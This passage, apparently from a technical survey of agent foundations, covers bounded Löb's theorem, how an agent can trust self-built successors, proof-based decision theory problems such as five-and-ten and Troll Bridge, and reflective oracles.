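These results are compatible with the bounded Löb theorem. To yield a proof of p, the theorem requires a single proof that □_n p → p holds for every n. S proves □_n p → p separately for each n, even when p is a contradiction, and its proofs of Con(n) get longer as n grows.

Friedman's bound shows why no single proof could replace the separate proofs of Con(n) for each n. If one proof of N characters established Con(n) for all n, substituting the numeral for a particular n would give a proof of Con(n) with about N characters plus a multiple of lg n. For large n, that is less than the n^ε characters the bound requires. Pudlák points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows indirectly from Friedman's bound by this argument.

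The steps in Critch's proof also give a rough lower bound on proof length for a single n. Suppose S proves □_n p → p in N characters, and let g be the length limit in the self-referring sentence ψ. As long as checking a proof of g characters fits within n, ψ has a proof only slightly longer than N. If that proof fits within g, S proves p. So when p has no proof, N can't be much smaller than the largest g for which the check fits within n.

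In the earlier example, which used invented constants, checking a proof takes ten times its length, and connecting lines add 2,000 characters when n is one million. The total, 11g + 2,000, must be at most 1,000,000, so g can be at most about 90,700. Any proof of Con(1,000,000) would therefore need at least about 88,700 characters. If checking is linear in proof length, this minimum grows in proportion to n, which is close to Pudlák's bound of n/(log n)².

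### A successor with ten times the search limit

An agent that searches proofs of up to one million characters could build a successor that searches up to ten million. To approve it, the agent needs a proof of roughly Con(10,000,000), ignoring the length r of the simulations. With the same invented constants, such a proof has at least about 907,000 characters. That is just below the agent's limit, so the Löb argument doesn't rule out approval. The argument would rule out approval of a successor with slightly more than eleven times the agent's limit.

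The shortest proof may be longer than this minimum. The table shows what happens under different assumptions about its length.

| Shortest proof of Con(n) | Characters needed to approve the successor | Largest successor limit the agent can approve |
|---|---|---|
| n/10 | 1 million | 10 million |
| n | 10 million | 1 million |
| 2n | 20 million | 500,000 |
| n² | 100 trillion | 1,000 |

The agent can approve the larger successor if the proof takes n/10 characters, but it can't approve even a copy of itself if the proof takes 2n. Nobody knows which case fits a realistic system, because the bounded consistency problem is still open.

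A separate, larger search limit for approvals, like the one suggested for PrudentBot, helps only once. The successor will use its own approval limit to build further successors, so the builder has to trust those longer proofs too. Whether the line of successors can continue indefinitely then depends on a constant factor in proof length that logicians usually ignore. Suppose proofs of Con(n) take 2n characters and the builder's longest search covers 20 million. Its successor's longest search can then cover 10 million, the next one's 5 million, and after 20 generations the limit is about 19 characters. If the proofs took n/10 characters, each generation could search ten times as far as the one before.

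### Chains of weaker and stronger theories

An extra axiom makes the proof needed for approval much shorter. In S+1, which is S plus the axiom that S is consistent, proving Con(n) takes only about lg n characters. A builder that uses S+1 can approve a successor that uses S, whatever the successor's search limit.

But the successor can't use S+1, because S+1 doesn't prove its own consistency. An agent that starts with five such axioms, one on top of another, can have five generations of successors, each with one axiom fewer. The last uses plain S, so it can't approve a successor in this way.

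Consistency isn't enough for some goals, such as eventually finishing a task. No finite simulation can refute a false claim that the task will eventually get done, so a consistent theory might prove one. The builder then needs an axiom stating that what S proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, note that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied sequences of theories in which each adds such axioms for the earlier ones. These sequences can continue past all finite levels. An agent at the first infinite level can choose a successor at any finite level, so it can have as many generations as it likes. It still has to choose a finite number, because every descending sequence of levels ends.

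Milawa is a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. It accepts a new checker only with a proof that everything the new one accepts was already provable with the old one. The new checker can be faster without requiring trust in any new theorem, but anyone who acts on its results still has to assume that the original checker was sound.

Search limits also make it possible to approve a successor with stronger axioms than the builder's. S can't prove that S+1 is consistent, but for each n it can prove by exhaustive checking that S+1 has no proof of a contradiction with at most n characters. Pudlák conjectures that these exhaustive proofs can't be replaced by ones of length polynomial in n. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, so it would be extremely hard.

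Some extra axioms allow shorter finite consistency proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) shows that Peano Arithmetic has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of the theory formed by adding "slow consistency" to its axioms. Slow consistency is a weakened consistency statement that Peano Arithmetic can't prove. If one theory has polynomial-length proofs of a second theory's finite consistency, and the second has them for a third, then the first also has them for the third.

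### Leaving the level open

Parametric polymorphism avoids losing one axiom per generation by replacing the fixed level with a variable. The successor must come with a proof that works for every value of the variable, so each generation has to meet the same requirement.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version called model polymorphism in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. If updates could not change the replacement mechanism, people would need to verify it only once. The problem is harder when updates can change the mechanism too.

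Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any updates it permits, behave safely for t updates. The method assumes an increasing sequence of strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by taking power sets or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Each cardinal provides a model in which the theorems of HOL are true, which implies that HOL is consistent, a fact HOL can't prove.

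1. People verify that the initial system behaves safely as long as it installs no update.
2. The system installs an update v only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).
3. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle states that if such a proof exists, and there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v) is true.
4. So if there are t + 1 of these cardinals, the initial system is safe for t + 1 updates.

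Inferring that a provable statement is true uses up one cardinal, but installing an update also reduces the number of remaining updates by one. The two changes cancel, so an update can use the same principle to approve its own successors.

The guarantee still depends on the assumption that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t, which HOL can't prove. The assumption holds in a suitable model if there is a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of cardinal whose existence set theorists often assume. The guarantee also covers only finite numbers of updates, so the designer has to express the goal as safety for t updates.

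The reflection principle covers proofs of every length, so it also covers a successor with a search limit, and the builder's proof doesn't get longer when that limit increases. Someone who doubts the large cardinals has less reason to accept the result. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the proof of these principles, with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script for the main step, but left the self-replacing system to future work.

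### A probabilistic truth predicate

Tarski's theorem rests on the liar sentence, which asserts its own falsehood. If a theory could define truth, the liar sentence would be true exactly when it was false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" in this theorem that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found by replacing truth with probability. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

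Let P give a probability to every sentence in a language that can itself talk about P. P is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives probability 1 to the theory's theorems. It is reflective if it satisfies the following rule for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

The rule avoids the liar paradox because its inequalities are strict. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were less than 1, then by the rule P would give probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and so to G, a contradiction. So P(G) = 1, and P also gives probability 1 to the false sentence "P(G) < 1". The rule allows this because it requires only that, for every open interval around 1, P give probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies in that interval. P's error about its own value is therefore smaller than any positive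 rational number.

P(G) can be below 1 by less than 1/n for every ordinary n only if there are numbers larger than all ordinary ones. The post *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective P gives all its weight to non-standard models, which contain such numbers. It also constructs an alternative on standard models that has many of the desired properties but obeys a weaker law for adding infinitely many probabilities.

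The existence proof maps each coherent distribution to the set of coherent distributions that are certain of every true open bound on the first one's values. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some distribution belongs to its own set. This shows that P exists but not how to compute it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

No computable P can be coherent over a theory like Peano Arithmetic. If a program could compute P to any precision, one could run it on each sentence until the estimate excluded either 0 or 1. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

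A limit-computable version does exist. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, an online post on work with Sam Eisenstat, defines one that a machine with a halting oracle can compute:

1. Ask the oracle whether the base theory refutes any finite description of the machine's own output. If it does, find the first refuted description and produce exactly that output.
2. Otherwise, list sentences about a coherent, reflective distribution one by one, using the oracle to keep only those consistent with the earlier ones. Read the probabilities off the resulting list.

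Step 1 ensures that a consistent theory has no such refutation, because the machine would find it and immediately make it false. The drawback is that the base theory can prove almost nothing specific about the distribution. A comment on the post argues that this may not matter, since the distribution could learn about itself from explicit observations.

The larger limitation for self-trust is that P can't be certain of both its own coherence and the general reflection rule. If it were, it would be certain that P(G) = 1, and so would have to give probability 0 to G, which denies this. P can be certain of each true open bound on its values, but not of the rule that covers them all. Similarly, S can prove each statement Con(n), but not that all of them hold. The post lists as an open question whether some weaker form of reflection would let a distribution give high probability to its own reflectivity.

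### Successor trust in 2025 and 2026

Several papers from 2026 discuss a different barrier, undecidability. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses self-referring constructions to derive limits on verifying a modification before an agent adopts it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a tower of supervisors, each certifying the one below. If the supervisors can run any program and modify themselves, no general procedure can determine whether a supervisor's verdict will still hold after that supervisor next modifies itself. Adding another supervisor doesn't solve this, because the same problem applies to the new one.

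Like FairBot_k, a builder doesn't need a procedure that is right about every program, because it can reject any successor for which it finds no proof. It rejects some good successors this way, but accepts no bad ones if S is sound. Löb's theorem is the more specific obstacle, since it prevents the builder from approving even a successor whose code it understands completely.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. S then does not have to prove its own soundness, but approximate trust lacks the guarantee that a proof would provide.

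Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Instead of relying on proofs, their agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Some of its actions change what it will do in a later situation. They ask whether the agent ever strictly prefers such a change to leaving its later self free to choose.

The question is easy to answer if the agent chooses its whole plan at once and only its behavior affects the outcome. For any plan that includes a self-modification, there is then an equally good plan that produces the same behavior without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so no trust is involved.

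Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, knowing its later decision rule but not its later choices. Under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that its separate choices don't work against each other. An agent could violate this if it had to press a green or red button twice, and received $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expected to press red the other time, it would press red this time too, and it would gain by modifying itself to press green both times.

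A more demanding assumption is that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its later best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The probabilistic truth predicate could handle these consistently, but it isn't computable. Demski and colleagues suggest starting instead from the computable method in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), though a tiling theorem based on it is still a conjecture.

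*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. To remove the incentive to self-modify entirely, ε would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible modifications at once.

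## Choosing an action by proving what follows from it

An agent can also use proofs to choose its actions. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a design that searches for proofs of "if I do a, the payoff is u" and takes the action with the best proved payoff. This design is a precise version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. UDT is meant for situations where the world depends on what an agent's decision procedure would choose, as well as on what the agent physically does.

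The agent is a program A, and its world is a program U that runs A and returns a payoff. A has the code of both programs. Both are deterministic, so A takes only one of its available actions, and it is logically impossible for it to take another. Soares and Fallenstein call the assumption that it does take another a counterpossible, and discuss proof search as one of two ways to reason about counterpossibles. In ordinary logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So if A doesn't take an action, it is true both that taking it yields nothing and that taking it yields a billion dollars. The agent must avoid acting on statements that are true only for this reason.

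### Newcomb's problem with transparent code

In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either the second of two boxes or both. The first box contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Whatever the second box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, but agents who take only the second box end up much richer if the predictor is reliable.

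Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes the problem as a program with two steps:

1. Run A. Put $1,000,000 in the second box if A takes one box, and nothing if A takes both.
2. Run A again, and pay out the contents of whatever it takes.

Both steps run the same program, so the prediction always matches the choice. S can prove from U's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. An agent that compares these two results takes one box. The argument for taking both boxes assumes that the choice can vary while the prediction stays fixed, which S proves is impossible.

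A does not need to be told which parts of U are copies of itself. It can use even a disguised copy, as long as S proves that the two programs are equivalent. The same reasoning makes two identical agents cooperate in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. In the discussion of the post, Slepnev called the case where the players run different programs moderately difficult and had no approach for players with different payoffs.

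### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and U returns the value of the bill the agent takes. S easily proves that taking the $5 bill yields 5 and taking the $10 bill yields 10. Benson-Tilsen (2014) shows in *UDT with known search order* how the agent can still take the $5 bill.

For each bill, the agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It starts with 5 for the $5 bill and with 0 for the $10 bill. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an unlimited search, but the bounded Löb theorem allows a similar argument for an agent A_k that searches proofs of up to k characters:

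1. Let p(k) be the sentence "A_k takes the $5". Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters.
2. A few more lines turn this into a proof that A_k doesn't take the $10, and then into a proof of "if A_k takes the $10, the payoff is 0". For large k, the whole proof fits within k characters.
3. A_k tries 0 first for the $10 bill, so it finds this proof and records 0.
4. "If A_k takes the $5, the payoff is 5" has a short proof from U's code. A_k tries 5 first for the $5 bill, so it records 5.
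5. Since 5 is more than 0, A_k takes the $5.
6. S can verify steps 1 to 5, so it proves that if p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, then p(k) is true. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The proof of p(k) is a fixed text plus the characters needed to write k, so for large k it is much shorter than k/2. The spurious proof that the $10 bill yields 0 is only slightly longer, so it is within the search limit, and A_k finds it before trying the payoff of 10.

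Every step in this reasoning is valid. The statement that taking the $10 yields 0 is true because A_k doesn't take the $10, and A_k doesn't take it because it found a proof of that statement.

The same argument can't show that A_k takes the $10. Even if S had a short proof that it does, A_k would still first search for a proof that the $10 yields 0. S would have to prove, for all k at once, that this search fails, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

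*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes a case in which another program, Q, supplies the agent's proof. The agent acts on any valid proof that one of its actions is best. Q searches only for a proof of the sentence X, "taking the $5 yields 5, and not taking it yields at most 5". If Q finds one, the agent takes the $5, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent ends up with $5. The proof is valid, so checking its validity doesn't protect the agent.

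This could also happen by accident. Suppose U runs a long calculation before paying out the $10. A non-spurious proof has to include the calculation, but a spurious proof can leave it out and may be much shorter. An agent that first considers actions with short proofs might find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

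Commenters on the post asked whether a world program could force this mistake on an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length. Slepnev didn't know, and a commenter's attempts to construct an example failed. To show that such an agent would act on a particular proof, S has to show that the agent's search finds no other usable proof earlier. Claims about failed searches also cause trouble for a bounded PrudentBot.

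### Asking about the best payoff first

Changing the order of the questions removes the problem. The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and checks whether S proves that some action yields it. If so, the agent takes that action at once; otherwise, it moves on to the next highest payoff.

*From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial by Benja Fallenstein, shows how to translate such an agent into provability logic. Let T be "the agent takes the $10", let W be "the payoff is 10", and let □ mean "S proves". Suppose the agent takes the $10 if S proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the $5. Its code then gives T ↔ □(T → W), and the world's code gives W ↔ T. Substituting T for W gives T ↔ □(T → T). S proves T → T because it is a tautology, so the agent takes the $10.

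This agent is safe in general because it acts on the first proof it finds. When it proves that an action yields u, it takes that action, which makes the "if" part of the proved statement true. If S is sound, the agent then receives u. A spurious proof of a high payoff can't exist, because the agent would take the action and make the statement false. Spurious proofs of lower payoffs may exist, but the agent never reaches them.

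With a halting oracle or in modal logic, the agent needs no special protection against spurious proofs. Slepnev therefore suggested, in a comment on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), that the problem lies in "the approximation, not the thing being approximated".

The order in which an agent checks what it can prove seems to matter more than the approximation does. Benson-Tilsen's agent has a halting oracle and still takes the $5 when it checks in the wrong order. A bounded agent that checks the best payoff first avoids this mistake, because the argument from soundness holds for proofs of any length. It receives at least the highest payoff that S can prove for any action within k characters. It may still earn less because of the bound. If the proof that the $10 yields 10 is too long, the agent takes the $5, having correctly proved that the $5 yields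 5.

An agent that asks about the best payoff first also needs a list of possible payoffs with a highest entry. An ordinary computer can't work through an infinite list, and many worlds don't have a finite list of payoffs.

### What a known search order guarantees

Benson-Tilsen worked out what an agent with a halting oracle does under every search order. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the first payoff it tries, because S always proves that the action leads to its true payoff. If S also proves that the action leads to a different payoff, then S proves that the agent doesn't take the action. S then proves that the action leads to any payoff at all, including the first one the agent tries.

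With two bills and no ties, the agent therefore takes the $5 bill exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill.

| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |
| 5 | 7 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the fourth row, a spurious proof that the $10 yields 7 would make the agent take the $10, which would make the proved statement false. In the third row, a spurious proof that the $10 yields 3 would make the agent take the $5 only if the agent recorded 5 for the $5. S can't prove that the agent would record 5, because an inconsistent S would also prove that the $5 yields 0.

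Benson-Tilsen also asks which order guarantees the best action if the designer knows only the available actions and the set of possible payoffs. The only such order starts, for every action, with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity if there is no highest one. If the agent started lower for some action, another action might have a true payoff above that starting point. The agent could then reject the first action whatever its true payoff.

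### Doing what one proves one will not do

Starting with infinity is another form of a rule that Vladimir Nesov proposed for these agents. Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks whether S proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. Its inventors call this rule "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent takes any action that S proves it won't take. If S is sound, the agent never has to apply this rule, since doing so would make a theorem of S false. But the rule prevents spurious proofs. In Newcomb's problem, suppose S proved that taking one box yields $42. S also proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. By the rule, the agent would then take one box, and S would be unsound. With a halting oracle, the agent therefore finds only the true payoffs, whatever order it searches in.

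A bounded agent needs this rule, or some substitute, if it accepts the first payoff it proves and can't start with the highest. The initial check also has to cover longer proofs than the payoff search does. If the payoff search covers proofs of up to k characters and the genuine proof of an action's payoff has h characters, a spurious proof and the genuine one together refute the action in about k + h characters. A check of that length would find the refutation, so the agent would take the action. With k at one million and h at 50,000, the check has to cover slightly more than 1,050,000 characters. If it covered only one million, the agent could miss the refutation and still find the spurious proof.

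Benson-Tilsen considers the rule unsatisfying because the agent sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is harder to apply when the agent reasons with probabilities. The agent could take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but with the probabilistic truth predicate of Christiano and colleagues, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitely small value.

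The agent can also act at random with a small probability, so that S can't rule out any action. Garrabrant describes this kind of exploration as the analogue of Nesov's rule for agents that learn by logical induction. Slepnev objects that in Newcomb's problem, the agent and the predictor's copy of it would need the same random draws. Independent draws don't help establish how the prediction depends on the choice, but by giving both the same draws, the designer in effect tells the agent where its copies are.

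One could also try to define spurious conditionals, for instance as those whose "if" part has a refutation shorter than the conditional's proof. Slepnev replied that changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others can defeat such a definition.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

More computing power can make an agent worse off. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem Gary Drescher described, an agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor with less computing power. The agent can run the predictor's calculation to find out what the second box contains. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out from the agent's code that the agent will reason this way, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas an agent that couldn't run the calculation might have taken only the second box and received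 $1,000,000.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post, proves one case of success and one of failure. It uses Peano Arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), which proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound. In both cases, the agent checks the best payoff first.

| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, up to N characters | One box | $1,000,000 |
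| ZFC, up to N characters | Peano Arithmetic, no limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the successful case, the agent's run is finite, so a proof in Peano Arithmetic can trace every step and establish what the agent does. ZFC has a short proof of this, and also proves that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves about the agent's action is true. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will predict correctly, and that taking one box yields $1,000,000.

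In the failed case, the predictor's run is finite, so the agent can follow it in Peano Arithmetic. If the second box is full, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000 and can't prove anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor leaves the second box empty.

A commenter on the post argues that taking both boxes may be reasonable here, since Peano Arithmetic doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields nothing, when the second box is empty because the agent takes both.

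The problem can't arise in Slepnev's model with a halting oracle. There, the prediction is the result of running A, and S can't prove what A will do without triggering Nesov's rule, so the agent can't learn the prediction before it chooses. Removing only the agent's search limit doesn't prevent the problem. In the failed case, the agent already searches without limit, and it can calculate the prediction because the predictor's search is bounded.

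*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a similar example with bargaining. A person and a powerful UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote only if the two add up to at most 10. The person can't predict the agent but knows that it is an excellent predictor, so the person writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best it can do against 9.

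### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem arises even for agents with unlimited search. In his post *Troll Bridge* (2019), Abram Demski explains the problem and credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. Staying yields 0 and crossing normally yields 10. But if the agent crosses and S is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

Suppose the agent crosses only if S proves that crossing yields 10. Let p be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". S can reason as follows:

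1. Suppose that S proves p, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if S proves that crossing yields 10. Together with p, this means that S proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. S can also check the proof that led the agent to cross, so S proves that the agent crosses. S is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if S proves p, then p is true. By Löb's theorem, S proves p.

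The agent stays and gets 0. If S is consistent, a program that always crosses gets 10.

It makes sense that this agent doesn't cross, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that S is consistent. Demski objects to its reasoning that crossing would guarantee an explosion, as if the agent's choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. Demski replied that a chess player, for example, should work out what a move leads to without first assuming that only a madman would play it.

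The mistake is worse in a version with probabilities. This agent assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove and maximizes expected payoff. It also crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, which is a form of Nesov's rule. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule. A similar argument from Löb's theorem makes the agent certain that crossing leads to an explosion. Because of this certainty, it stays even if an explosion would lower its payoff by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10.

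The argument depends on what the agent does by default, but one can change the troll to match that default. Demski calls the result a catch-22, because agents need something like Nesov's rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule makes them vulnerable to the troll. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, used an abstract form of the problem to argue against judging conditionals by the lengths of their proofs.

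The troll is an idealization too, because no program can determine whether S is consistent. A computable troll could check only for contradictions of at most n characters. S can prove that there are none, so an agent that can search far enough to find that proof can show that the bridge is safe and cross it. If the shortest such proof is much longer than the agent's search limit, the agent stays where it is.

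### Optimality results and their conditions

Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional if S proves that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it chooses. Fallenstein proved that for every such problem there is a true axiom that, when added to S, lets the modal agent that checks first for a proof of the best payoff get the best payoff any agent could get. The axiom can state what each action yields. The agent then proves that the best action has the best payoff, and soundness rules out a proof that any action does better.

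*Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, a follow-up prompted by a suggestion from Paul Christiano, compares the agent with any other modal decision procedure. If the agent's theory is sound and proves which action the other procedure takes and what payoff it gets, the agent does at least as well. The agent can then prove that taking the same action would yield the same payoff, so it either takes that action or first finds one at least as good.

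A comment on the follow-up shows that a strong enough consistency axiom can serve as the extra axiom, which needn't describe the problem. In the Kripke model, such an axiom rules out all worlds below some number n. The actions and payoffs stop changing at some world, so if n is high enough, the strengthened theory proves how the problem really turns out. According to the comment, the result also holds for agents that use Nesov's rule.

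The first version of Troll Bridge is provably extensional, since the consistency of S doesn't depend on the agent. An agent that searches in S+1, which includes the axiom that S is consistent, proves that crossing yields 10 and crosses. But if the troll checks the consistency of whatever theory the agent uses, it checks S+1, and the agent stays again.

No modal agent is optimal for every provably extensional problem. For any agent, one can write a world that determines what that agent would do there, then gives the second-best payoff for that action and the best payoff for every other action. The payoff depends only on the action, but that agent never gets the best payoff. An agent with a stronger consistency axiom can get it, but one can then write another world where the stronger agent doesn't.

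The results also don't extend to problems in which the world predicts the agent's action by searching for proofs. In one such problem, with actions a and b, the agent gets a reward if S proves that it takes a. In another, with the same actions, it gets the reward if S proves that it takes b. A program that always takes a gets the reward in the first problem, and one that always takes b gets it in the second, but no modal agent gets it in both. At world 0 of the Kripke model every □ sentence is true, so a modal agent takes the same action there whichever problem it faces. If that action is a, S can't prove that the agent takes b in the second problem, and if it is b, S can't prove that the agent takes a in the first.

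## Reflective oracles and one-shot games

In Matching Pennies, two deterministic players who know each other's code cannot both predict the other correctly. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by predicting probabilities and by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

### The two conditions

Consider programs that can flip coins and query an oracle O. A query consists of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks roughly whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may query O too. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every program M that halts with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1:

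- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

Separate calls to O are independent, even if they repeat the same query. Without this rule, the second player in Matching Pennies could send O the first player's query, get the same random answer and pick the opposite side.

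*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a reflective oracle as replacing the hierarchy of ever-stronger oracles with a single oracle that can answer questions about the machines that use it.

A program can estimate another program's probability by querying O with different values of p. Each query halves the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about a thousandth. But no number of queries can show that the probability is exactly p, which is the one case in which O may randomize.

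### A program that contradicts the oracle

Let M be a machine that queries the oracle O about whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of O's answer. If O returns 1 with probability x, then M returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If x is below 1/2, M returns 1 with probability above 1/2. O must then always answer 1, so x would be 1.
- If x is above 1/2, M returns 1 with probability below 1/2. O must then always answer 0, so x would be 0.
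- If x is exactly 1/2, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and O may randomize as it does.

Only the last case is consistent. O still answers every other question about M definitely and correctly. It answers 1 when asked whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.49, and 0 when asked whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 0.51. If M used a threshold of 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give x = 0.7.

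Suppose a program asks O about its own output, with a threshold of 1/2, and returns O's answer unchanged. O can then consistently answer 1 always, never or half the time, so the two conditions allow many different reflective oracles.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

A graph shows how the existence proof works for the self-contradicting program. It plots each guess for x against the answers that the two conditions then allow. The conditions require 1 if the guess is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above, but they permit every value from 0 to 1 if the guess is exactly 1/2. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, which contains the point where the guess and the answer are both 1/2. Without this line, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and no guess would match its required answer.

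Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to all programs and queries at once:

1. Guess a number for every query, to stand for the probability that O answers 1. Also guess a number for every program at every stage of its run, to stand for the probability that it will return 1.
2. Revise the numbers for the queries by the two conditions. Where a program's number equals the threshold, permit any revision from 0 to 1.
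3. Revise each program's number by looking one step ahead. If the program is about to flip a coin or call O, average the numbers for the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If it has halted, use its output.
4. Every guess has at least one permitted revision, and any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. If a sequence of guesses and their revisions converges, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the guesses. By a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many dimensions, some guess is then a permitted revision of itself.
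5. For such a guess, following each program step by step shows that its number is its true probability of returning 1, provided that it halts with probability 1. The answers to the queries therefore satisfy both conditions.

Kakutani's theorem was also used to prove that the probabilistic truth predicate of Christiano and colleagues exists, and in neither case does it give a method for computing the result. The existence proof for reflective oracles extends to programs that might run forever. For these, O answers as if each run that never halts had instead output 0 or 1 with some probability.

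A more general form of the theorem lets us fix O's answers to some queries in advance and still find an oracle that satisfies the conditions on all the others.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can use O to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's action set to a. To represent the agent's uncertainty, W can first draw a hypothesis about the world at random. A function u gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1.

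The agent can't simply run W many times and average the scores, because W may contain other agents that would run simulations of this one. Instead, Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E:

1. Run W(1) and W(0) and score both outcomes.
2. Return 1 with probability (u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2, and otherwise return 0.

E's probability of returning 1, averaged over the randomness in W, is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected score. The agent therefore queries O about E with a threshold of 1/2 and takes the action O returns, without running E.

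Suppose action 0 yields $20 and action 1 yields $15, with scores of 1 and 0.75 respectively. E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so O answers 0 and the agent gets $20. When the expected scores are equal, O may give either answer, and both actions are optimal. An agent with more actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

This agent follows causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. It avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem because it simulates the actions it won't take instead of proving conditionals about them. But its designer has to supply W, and so has to decide in advance what the action affects. In Newcomb's problem, a causal model keeps the contents of the second box fixed, so the agent takes both boxes.

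### From single decisions to Nash equilibrium

Nothing changes if W contains other agents of the same kind. In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second players pick heads. The winner scores 1 and the loser 0.

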